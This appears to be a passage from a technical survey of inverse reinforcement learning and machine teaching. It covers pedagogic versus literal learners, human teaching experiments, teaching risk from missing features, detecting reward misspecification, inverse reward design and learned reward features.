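3. Use SCOT to choose the same number of demonstrations for the candidate, and score them in the same way.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black cells in which the agent can move left or right. The learner sees one demonstration that covers only part of the row. Several policies fit it, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to all the rewards behind them, including one in which black is better than both other colours. If that were the true reward, a good teacher would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the right. The teacher did not, so BIO-IRL favours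 a reward in which orange and black are equally good and both are better than white.

Brown and Niekum also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball starts in one of 36 positions on a table and has to reach one of four corner bins. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for the table. Across 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. SCOT chose the demonstrations, as BIO-IRL assumes, so the test shows the benefit of a correct assumption about the teacher. It didn't measure how well BIO-IRL learns when that assumption is wrong. BIO-IRL also takes more computation, because it computes the best lesson for every candidate reward it evaluates.

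### Settling the goal in one round

A learner that expects teaching can sometimes work out the goal from a single action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

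First consider a literal robot, which assumes that the human ignores it. A human who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. For the tall shape, either block can come first, so the robot expects the side half the time. If its initial probability for the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises this to at most

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the result is only one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and completes it by placing the last block on top. If the human instead places a block on top, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. So a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it when b is below one third, however reliably they act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because the human cannot correct its mistaken belief in time.

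Now suppose the robot expects a human who predicts how a literal robot would respond. With b = 0.2 and some noise in the literal robot's choices (β = 1), the human's expected rewards are:

| Human's first block | Human wants the wide shape | Human wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now prefers the top, because a block there makes the literal robot certain of the shape. If the human always picks the better action, a block at the side therefore means the wide shape, and the robot's probability for that shape rises from 20% to 100%. If the human is noisy, with β = 5, it rises to 71%, still well above the literal robot's limit of 33%.

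Without noise, the imagined literal robot would complete the tall shape after either first block, so a human who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer the top.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and sending the signal does not reduce the reward. The team then gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

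The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ and sending some signals reduces the reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work any games in which an action only partly reveals the goal.

### When the two sides make different assumptions

Teaching can help a great deal when both sides expect it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a cooking task with four possible recipes and a noisily rational human (β = 5). The team made the right meal 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected teaching, compared with 46% under standard IRL. With a much noisier human (β = 1), the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

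The obvious objection is that the robot may be wrong about whether the human is teaching. In the block game with b = 0.2, the four combinations give these results if the human makes no mistakes:

| Robot | Human | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Expects teaching | Teaches | 100% |
| Literal | Teaches | 80% |
| Literal | Ignores the robot | 80% |
| Expects teaching | Ignores the robot | 60% |

In the last case, a human who wants the tall shape places the first block at the side half the time, and the robot then wrongly builds the wide shape. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time.

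Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the combinations can never fall in a different order, apart from ties, in any game with a shared reward. The proof has one step for each pair of neighbouring rows:

1. The robot that expects teaching is the best response to a human who teaches, so the literal robot cannot do better with that human.
2. With the literal robot, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who ignores the robot, because improving the result is the purpose of teaching.
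3. The literal robot is the best response to a human who ignores it, so the robot that expects teaching cannot do better with that human.

The literal robot is therefore safer if the designer does not know how the human will behave, but it is not necessarily better on average. In the block game, the robot that expects teaching does better on average if more than half of its users teach. How people actually behave therefore matters, and the next section covers the evidence.

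A more accurate model of human behaviour is not guaranteed to solve the problem. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but is worse at inferring the goals behind it. The more accurate model correctly gives one action the same probability under both possible goals, so observing that action provides no evidence about the goal. The other model wrongly makes the action twice as likely under the second goal, which happens to help because that goal is behind two of the three cases of the action in the data.

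Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives the human more control, whether or not its model is accurate. In the block game, a human facing this robot can get either shape by choosing the right first block, while a human facing the literal robot cannot get the wide shape. This argument is good when users can find out how the robot interprets their actions, but it does not help someone who wants the tall shape, starts at the side and gets no second chance.

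Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than what the robot assumes about it. They varied both in a cooking game with four recipes. In the table, an expert ignores what the robot will infer, and the percentages show how often the team made the right recipe.

| Human | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect expert | Robot expects a noisy expert |
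|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

A human who taught did well even with a robot that expected a perfect expert. Wrongly expecting a teacher reduced success most when the human was a noisy expert, from 48% to 36% or 41%. These results support Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should make robots easier to teach instead of relying on robots that expect teaching.

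Even if both sides expect teaching, they must agree on what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. The opposite convention would work just as well if the robot expected it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method settles on one meaning by starting from what a human would do if they ignored the robot. This is why a block at the side comes to mean the wide shape in the block game.

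The teacher can also be wrong about what the learner already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies this with four simulated teachers who take turns and do not see each other's lessons. Each lesson is a comparison between two pieces of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Before each turn, the learner can show the teacher a comparison whose answer it already knows, choosing the one that will most correct the teacher's beliefs about the learner.

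With 20 features, the learner needed about 32 comparisons to reach a set level of accuracy when it chose them itself. It needed about 16 when the comparisons came from teachers who always knew what it had learned. This rose to about 22 when the teachers missed each other's lessons, and the learner's statements reduced it to about 19. Reporting only the learner's average belief did not help with 20 or more features. In these simulations the learner knew exactly what each teacher believed about it, which would be much harder with people.

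## Do people teach the way the models predict?

People who know that someone will learn from their behaviour change it in roughly the ways the models predict. But they choose much less informative demonstrations than an algorithm would, and it is not clear that a robot benefits from assuming it is being taught.

### A model of showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, distinguish between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. Their model of showing has three steps:

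1. For every possible reward R, compute how likely a noisily rational demonstrator is to take each route while simply doing the task.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to compute P(R | route), the probability that an observer who expects such a demonstrator would assign to R after seeing the route.
3. Let the teacher choose each route with probability proportional to P(R | route)^α, where R is now the true reward.

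With α = 1, the teacher picks each route with probability proportional to how strongly an observer would infer the true reward from it. As α grows, the teacher picks the clearest route more and more often.

Milli and Dragan give an example that is small enough to work through. A person can reach a goal over grass or over pavement, and the two routes are equally good if grass is allowed. The observer knows that pavement is allowed but thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is not. Someone who is only doing the task takes each route half the time if grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it isn't. Seeing the person on the grass therefore settles the question. After seeing the person on the pavement, the observer's probability that grass is allowed should be

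0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

If grass is allowed, the teacher compares a probability of 1 for the grass route with 1/3 for the pavement. The teacher then walks on the grass 75% of the time with α = 1 and 90% of the time with α = 2.

In the third step, the reward that the teacher collects along the way matters only because it affects what the observer would infer, so the model can predict detours and even loops. Suppose a step onto an orange tile is three times as likely if orange is safe as if it is dangerous. Two such steps multiply the observer's odds that orange is safe by nine, so walking back and forth over orange tiles is a good way to show that they are safe.

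### Showing a goal

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a small grid with three marked cells, one of which held the reward. Ho and colleagues told everyone where the reward was. They paid one group for reaching it and the other according to how well a partner would do after watching their moves.

One marked cell was in the lower right corner, and another was higher up on the right. People could reach the higher cell by going right and then up, or up and then right. Someone who goes right first could be heading for the corner, so the model predicts that people who are showing will go up first.

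For each of the two goals with a clearer route, people who were showing the task took that route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing it. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it appeared even though entering the goal already reveals which one it is. Still, people who were showing the task took a less clear route about 39% of the time.

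When the goal was in the corner, they were also more likely to swerve, which the model did not predict. They changed direction more than once on the way in 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may swerve to signal that they are heading directly for the corner.

### Showing which tiles are safe

The second experiment used tile colours as reward features. White tiles were worth nothing and the yellow goal was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. The 58 participants first practised with all eight. Ho and colleagues then told them which colours were safe in each round and asked half of them just to play. The researchers told the other half that another person would watch their moves and apply what they showed to a different grid, and that this person's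 points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Times a person returned to a cell | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts. People who were showing walked over several safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and looped where two safe colours met.

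Both groups earned about the same number of points. Steps and safe tiles carried no penalty, so people could teach without losing any points. The experiment therefore could not test how much reward a person would give up to inform a learner, which is the trade-off in the theory of instructive demonstrations.

Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm that searches for the most probable weights and does not assume the routes were chosen to teach. It estimated the weights more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing the task.

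The model of showing also fitted the teachers' moves better than ordinary planning did, but this is less impressive because it had more parameters to adjust. Ho and colleagues fitted them separately for each of the eight rewards, and the best value of α ranged from 1 to 20.

Later work on the same data addressed both this problem and the missing cost of teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe a teacher who plans one step at a time and receives

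R + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward).

Here R is the ordinary reward for the step and κ is how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. Because the teacher plans over both the grid and the observer's beliefs, the model can account for a person who repeats certain moves for emphasis.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted a model of this kind to each participant. Ordinary planning is a special case of the model, so they could test whether its additional parameters improved the fit by more than chance would. The parameters did so for people who were showing the task (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for people who were only doing it (p = 0.15). In a further experiment, people lost a point for each step and had to show which tiles let them jump over dangerous ones. The model that plans for the observer's beliefs again predicted behaviour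 best.

### What human observers learned

The teachers in these experiments had no real pupils, so Ho and colleagues tested whether people could learn from them by showing the 464 recorded routes to new participants. Each participant saw one route and judged whether each colour was safe. Half were told that the person who took the route was trying to show them the colours. Two participants saw each route under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,856 participants.

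Routes from people who had been showing raised observers' odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.5. Telling observers to expect teaching raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, which was barely significant. It also raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

In theory, this instruction should help when the demonstrator was teaching and hurt when they were not. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between the two cases (p = 0.52), so the experiment gives no clear evidence that wrongly expecting a teacher misled people.

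### Untrained teachers and written advice

People who try to teach can do better than people who don't and still teach badly. Cakmak and Lopes measured how far people fall short of their teaching algorithm, using the two maps and four tasks they had tested it on. The 80 participants clicked on starting cells, and the program drew the optimal route from each. This prevented mistakes in the route, but people could choose only where to start and, in two of the tasks, how many demonstrations to give.

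Half of the participants were asked only to pick the most informative paths. The other half were also given advice based on the algorithm, which was to show every kind of terrain and to start where the alternative routes are nearly as good as the best one. The table gives the number of people out of 10 who taught optimally and the average share of possible weights that remained consistent with their demonstrations.

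| Task | Optimal, no advice | Optimal, with advice | Weights left, no advice | Weights left, with advice | Weights left, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, equal ground | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| One goal, dark ground costs 10 times as much | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equal goals | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Two goals, one worth twice as much | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

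Only 5 of 40 people taught optimally without advice, compared with 17 of 40 who received it. One of the five said they had tried to include as many crossroads as possible, so these successes were not all luck.

The advice reduced the remaining uncertainty in every task, but with 10 people per group the reduction was statistically significant only in the second task (p < 0.05). Even there, the people who received advice left 500 times as many weights consistent with their demonstrations as the algorithm did. Some assumed the longest path must be the most informative, while others started too close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations.

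More thorough training may work better than a paragraph of advice. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, a study with 20 participants, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) used augmented-reality guidance to train novices to demonstrate tasks to a robot. Even after the guidance was removed, robots taught by trained people succeeded at moving blocks 63 percentage points more often than robots taught by untrained people. The study shows that people can learn to teach and keep the skill, but it used a physical task without hand-designed reward features, so the size of the gain may not carry over to gridworlds.

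### Should a robot assume that people teach?

In the grass example, when a robot that expects a teacher with α = 1 sees the person on the pavement, it lowers to 20% its probability that grass is allowed. A literal robot lowers it to 33%, which is correct if the person is only doing the task. The first robot is then too sure that grass is forbidden. If the person is teaching, the correct probability is 20%, so the literal robot is not sure enough.

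The theorem by Milli and Dragan implies that the first error can never be the less harmful one. They checked this on the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles. Each simulated robot started with equal belief in the eight rewards, updated after every move and guessed the most probable reward. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. literal robot, person showing
2. robot that expects teaching, person showing
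3. literal robot, person doing
4. robot that expects teaching, person doing

The first pair did significantly better than the last, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also predicts that the second pair does best, but the first pair, which has the literal robot, did better. This lead was not statistically significant, so the data show no measurable benefit from expecting teaching but do not establish that the literal robot is better with people who teach.

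The robot that expects teaching did perform best when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that affects the result. Some of the people asked to show the task may simply have done it. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the model of showing was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group.

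Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, with 70% of people teaching and the rest only doing the task. The accuracy of the robot that expects teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The first robot was also 90% accurate when each person instead switched between teaching and doing the task from one move to the next, at a rate estimated for that person. It was 97% accurate when everyone switched at the same average rate, so differences between people seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

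This explains only part of the result, because a robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot in the simulations. People must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified. Giving the robot the mixed model, which predicted people's moves much better, did not improve its guesses about the reward.

Human observers, by contrast, gained a little from expecting teaching. Their expectations of how other people teach may be more accurate than the robot's formula. Milli and Dragan also scored guesses more strictly, counting one as correct only if it was right about all three colours, whereas Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately. For a designer, the benefit of expecting teaching is small at best and depends on a model of teaching that fits some people poorly.

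### People learning a robot's weights

The roles can also be reversed, with the robot teaching a person. Someone who works with a robot needs to predict what it will do, and may be able to infer its weights by watching it. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested whether the demonstrations that best teach an IRL algorithm also teach people. Their 162 participants learned about robots in three gridworlds, each with a step cost and two other features. In one of them, a delivery robot avoids mud unless the detour is too long. Participants knew the features but not the weights. After watching the demonstrations, they had to draw the robot's best route in six new layouts.

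In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per grid. Some saw the set that SCOT chose as most informative for an ideal IRL learner, and others saw the same number of less informative demonstrations. Those who saw SCOT's set drew the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% and 67% for the medium and least informative sets. The differences were not significant, and SCOT's set showed no sign of the advantage that IRL predicts. People also tended to rate the more informative demonstrations as less informative.

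An algorithm can work out exactly where a trade-off lies from a single demonstration that a person may find hard to interpret without easier examples. However, showing easier examples first did not improve overall scores in the second study, where 108 people saw five demonstrations per grid. Presentation made more difference, as people got 45% of the hardest tests right when consecutive layouts looked alike and had little clutter, and 31% when the layouts were varied and cluttered.

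The geometry of consistent weights was much better at predicting which tests people would find hard. A rough idea of the robot's preferences is enough to find the correct route if many different weights lead to it, but if few do, the person has to know the weights quite precisely. People got 89% of the tests that were easy by this measure right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose demonstrations according to what the learner probably believes already. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a step and 3 for mud. A robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud shows that the mud penalty is at least 2. The person may now expect the robot to take even four extra steps to avoid mud. The most useful next demonstration is then one where it goes through the mud rather than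 take those four steps, which shows that the penalty is at most 4. SCOT's inequalities come from changing one action at a time and then following the robot's own policy, so they can miss the route the person expected.

The new method samples weights that the learner might still believe, works out the route each predicts, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most weights. Lee and colleagues compared it with their earlier method in a study with 212 people, after excluding 4. By the end, the demonstrations from both methods were consistent with the same set of weights.

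| Tests | Earlier method | Demonstrations chosen for the learner's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

Both differences were significant but largely cancelled out, and the new method had no significant effect overall. It also took people more mental effort. The loss on easy tests came from the version that taught all the features at once, in which people got 75% right. When the demonstrations introduced the features gradually, people got 91% right. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too surprising to follow.

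Testing people during the lesson can also show what they have misunderstood. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) compares demonstrations alone, demonstrations with tests and corrections, and a third version that also gives remedial demonstrations after a wrong answer. Narayan (2025) reports in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that feedback on tests has improved people's predictions of a robot's behaviour.

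Narayan added a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations from two gridworlds and took practice tests with feedback. One group only drew the robot's route, another also explained their reasoning, and the third began by explaining what was wrong with an incorrect route. Narayan took these routes from the most common mistakes in an earlier study. Thirty participants returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

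None of the study's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or regret on either test, or in how demanding they found the lesson. Narayan nevertheless concludes in the abstract that incorrect examples and explanations improve retention. Average scores rose between the two tests in the groups that gave explanations and fell in the group that did not, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret). With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

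The written explanations are more informative about how people learn. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly discussed the penalties for features and the trade-offs between them, which is similar to how an IRL algorithm works. These people generally predicted the robot's behavior better than those who tried to copy earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. But each of the other groups had only one to four people. Understanding the robot also makes its trade-offs easier to describe, so discussing trade-offs may be a result of understanding the robot rather than the cause.

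## What happens when the features are wrong, missing or unknown?

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter gave the learner the same features that generated the reward, which is the main objection to generalizing from the results. A learner that knows that only steps, mud and cliffs matter has just three numbers to find. Someone teaching a household robot would first have to work out which features matter, and that may be the hardest part of the problem.

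A missing feature can also make the learner infer the wrong weights for the features it does have. Suppose a learner in the 8 by 8 grid knows about steps and mud but not about the cliff. It sees the demonstrator take the detour over the top, which has a discounted step count of 11.64, instead of the route along the cliff, which has a count of 7.40. Both routes avoid the mud, so to this learner they differ only in length. A negative step weight would make the shorter route better, and a positive one would make it better never to reach the goal. The detour is therefore optimal only if the step weight is zero, and the learner concludes that the demonstrator doesn't mind how long the trip takes. An agent with these weights might walk along the cliff, with a regret of 3.51, or stand still forever, with a regret of 8.36.

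Abbeel and Ng gave a partial reply in their 2004 paper. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features cannot express, and its size never exceeds e_max. Over a whole run, these errors add up to at most e_max/(1−γ). They can hide some of the expert's reward and some of the learner's losses, so a learner that exactly matches the expert's feature counts loses at most

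2 e_max / (1−γ).

The possible loss is proportional to the largest error, so nearly correct features do little harm, but leaving out the cliff causes a large error. The closest fit sets the step and mud weights to −2 each, which is correct for mud but off by 1 in every other non-goal cell. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 40, nearly five times the loss from standing still forever. In a real problem, nobody could calculate the bound, because e_max depends on the true reward.

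### Noisy and rescaled features

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) tested how much inaccurate features matter. They compared Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm with their own method, which adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy takes the same actions as the expert. Their method has three versions, which choose each adjustment differently. One, the natural gradient, is designed so that the result does not depend on how the features are scaled or mixed.

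Neu and Szepesvári tested the effect of altered features on a 10 by 10 grid with five random features and weights between −1 and 1. Moves succeeded 70% of the time, and the learner saw ten optimal demonstrations of 100 steps each. In one condition, they mixed the features using a random matrix, so the true reward could still be written as a weighted sum of the features. In another, they added random noise to each feature, up to half of that feature's largest value, so the true reward might no longer be a weighted sum of the features. They scored the learner by the squared differences between its action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the cells that the expert visits.

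| Method | Correct features | Mixed features | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.005 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Adaptive step sizes | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Plain gradient | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.247 |

If both policies choose a single action in each cell, a score of 0.247 means they disagree on about 12% of the expert's moves, and 0.016 means less than 1%. The comparison favoured Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, because Neu and Szepesvári scored it by the best policy it found. A learner that matches feature counts inherits the errors in the features, but one that fits the expert's actions can use an incorrect reward as long as that reward leads to the right moves. The test measured only how well the learner copied the expert in the same grid. A reward that fits by compensating for noisy features could still fail in a new layout.

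Neu and Szepesvári also point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes the features have the right scale. In the six-cell grid, suppose the grey feature is 0.01 on the grey cell instead of 1, so its true weight is −400. A learner could bump into the wall three times at the top right and then cross the grey cell. Its white count would equal the expert's at 3.439 and its grey count would differ by less than 0.007, but it would lose 2.62 in true reward. The guarantee covers only weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

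### Teaching the features too

A teacher may be able to tell the learner about a missing feature. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees only some of the features, or only certain mixtures of them. They describe what it sees with a matrix A, so a cell with true features φ(s) appears to the learner as Aφ(s). They then define the teaching risk as

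ρ = max w·v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0.

Each v is a feature change that the learner cannot see, and ρ measures how much such a change can affect the true reward. The true weights have length 1, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the learner lacks some of the features, ρ is the length of the vector of missing weights. In the 8 by 8 grid, where the normalised weights are −0.27, −0.80 and −0.53, ρ is 0.53 for a learner without the cliff feature and 0.80 for one without the mud feature.

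A learner that matches every count it can see loses at most ρ times the distance between its full feature counts and the teacher's, and the loss can reach this limit. For example, a learner without the cliff feature could wait at S for eight steps and then walk along the cliff. It would match the detour's step and mud counts exactly, but its cliff count would be 2.57 instead of 0. Its loss would be 0.53 × 2.57, or about 1.38 (5.15 with the original weights).

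An optimal demonstration may not be the safest one for a learner that can't observe all the reward features. Haug and colleagues show this with a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells. Going left and alternating between the two worst cells looks the same to the learner, so it could do that instead. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns less reward, but the worst the learner can then do is alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left.

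Better still, the teacher can reduce the risk itself. Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds:

1. For each feature the teacher could explain, compute the teaching risk that would remain if the learner knew it.
2. Teach the feature that leaves the lowest risk.
3. Give the learner demonstrations, and let it match their counts in the features it now knows.

In the 8 by 8 grid, a learner that knows only about steps has a risk of 0.96. Teaching it about mud lowers the risk to 0.53, while teaching it about the cliff lowers the risk only to 0.80, so TRGREEDY teaches mud first. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list of features because it could otherwise define the true reward as a single feature and remove all the risk.

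The main experiments used a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 blocks of four cells, with one feature per block and random weights. Haug and colleagues first gave each learner between one and 100 random mixtures of these features. Performance varied less from learner to learner as the teaching risk fell. But many learners did well even at high risk, especially with little discounting, because finding one good block was then enough, even if it was far away. The bound is therefore too pessimistic for a typical learner.

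They then compared three ways of choosing from 70 random features, over 100 new grids with γ = 0.9. TRGREEDY did significantly better than choosing features at random. A third method, which simulated the learner with each available feature and picked the one that gave the best performance, did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and an account of what the learner cannot see. That account may be harder to get than the weights when the learner is a person or a neural network.

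### Recognising that no weights fit

Haug and colleagues also prove that when the teaching risk is above zero, optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, but in a finite grid the boundary has corners. Still, the result suggests that a learner could notice it lacks a feature when the demonstrator keeps acting in ways that no weights explain well.

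*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a method. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner would choose whichever available weights fit the push best, however poor the fit. Even a learner that tracks its uncertainty would only compare its hypotheses with each other, without checking whether they are all wrong.

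Bobu and colleagues' robot infers β along with the weights, instead of fixing it in advance. If some weights explain the person's behaviour well, high values of β become more probable. If none do, the behaviour looks random under all of them and β falls. Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that none of the weights capture what the person wants.

In the 8 by 8 grid, suppose a learner knows that the step weight is −1, thinks β is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and considers a route through the mud, one along the cliff and a detour over the top. Without the cliff feature, it expects the detour 33% of the time with β = 0 and at most 1.4% of the time with β = 1, whatever the mud penalty. After seeing one detour, it lowers the probability that β = 1 from 50% to 4%. A learner that has the cliff feature and the true weights expects the detour 83% of the time with β = 1, so the same observation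 raises that probability to 71%.

The method can miss a problem if the learner has too much freedom to explain the behaviour. If the learner above did not know the step weight, it could set that weight to zero. With a large mud penalty and β = 1, it would then expect the detour about half the time, so seeing the detour would be little evidence of a problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse with more expressive sets of rewards. They suggest collecting more varied input, since each action might fit some hypothesis but no single hypothesis would fit them all. A low β is also ambiguous, because a careless demonstrator produces one too.

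### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can also leave out a feature when they write a reward themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. The reward therefore has no penalty for lava, and the robot drives through it when it encounters some.

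Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the maps they had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on those maps:

P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·μ).

Here μ is the vector of feature counts the robot would collect on the training map if it followed the written weights, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer the true weights. One of the paper's approximations runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with counts μ. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, keeps the same assumption about designers and requires only a prior over true rewards that the robot can approximately update.

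If the training map has no lava, the lava count is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The written reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and its belief about lava's weight stays at the prior. To make the robot cautious under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw many possible weight vectors from its posterior and plan for the worst case among them.

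The six-cell grid shows why the caution is necessary. Suppose the designer has only seen white cells and writes −1 for white and 0 for grey. A robot that takes these weights literally crosses the grey cell, because it expects −1 for crossing and −3.439 for going around. If the robot instead knows that the grey weight could be anywhere from −10 to 10, the average is still 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward also crosses. But in the worst case crossing is worth −10, so a cautious robot goes around.

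Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. The tests used random written rewards, so they did not show whether real designers behave as the method assumes.

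A harder version had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer's reward was based on examples of dirt, grass and the target only. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of the raw numbers, because many rewards that penalise lava fit the training maps equally well. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The labels made the cautious robot's inference harder, because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the labelled map and work out how uncertain to be about it.

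A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the true grey weight in the example were +4, going around would lose 6.04. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue colour values. A weighted sum of those values is unlikely to express what the designer wants.

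### Learning the features

Other methods try to build the missing features from simpler measurements. In 2010 Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed a method that alternates between finding rewards for the cells that explain the demonstrations and fitting a decision tree to those rewards. The branches of the tree, such as "less than 3 cells from a red object", become the features for the next round.

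The reward in their Objectworld grid needs this kind of combination. A cell is worth +1 if it is within 3 cells of an object with one outer colour and within 2 cells of an object with another. It is worth −1 if it is near only the first colour, and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be 1 when the cell is near the first and second colours respectively, and 0 when it is not. The reward is then

R = −a + 2ab.

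Even with a constant added, the weighted sum of a and b with the smallest maximum error is b − 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in all four cases. It ignores the first colour and rewards the second everywhere. Adding the product ab as a feature makes the fit exact, so the learner has to discover that this product matters.

Levine and colleagues' 2011 method does this with a Gaussian process, which assumes that cells with similar measurements have similar rewards and learns which measurements matter. Maximum-entropy deep IRL, which Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner introduced in 2015, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Training works much as before, but adjusts the network instead of one weight per feature. The network may have many solutions that are best only locally, a problem that doesn't arise with linear weights.

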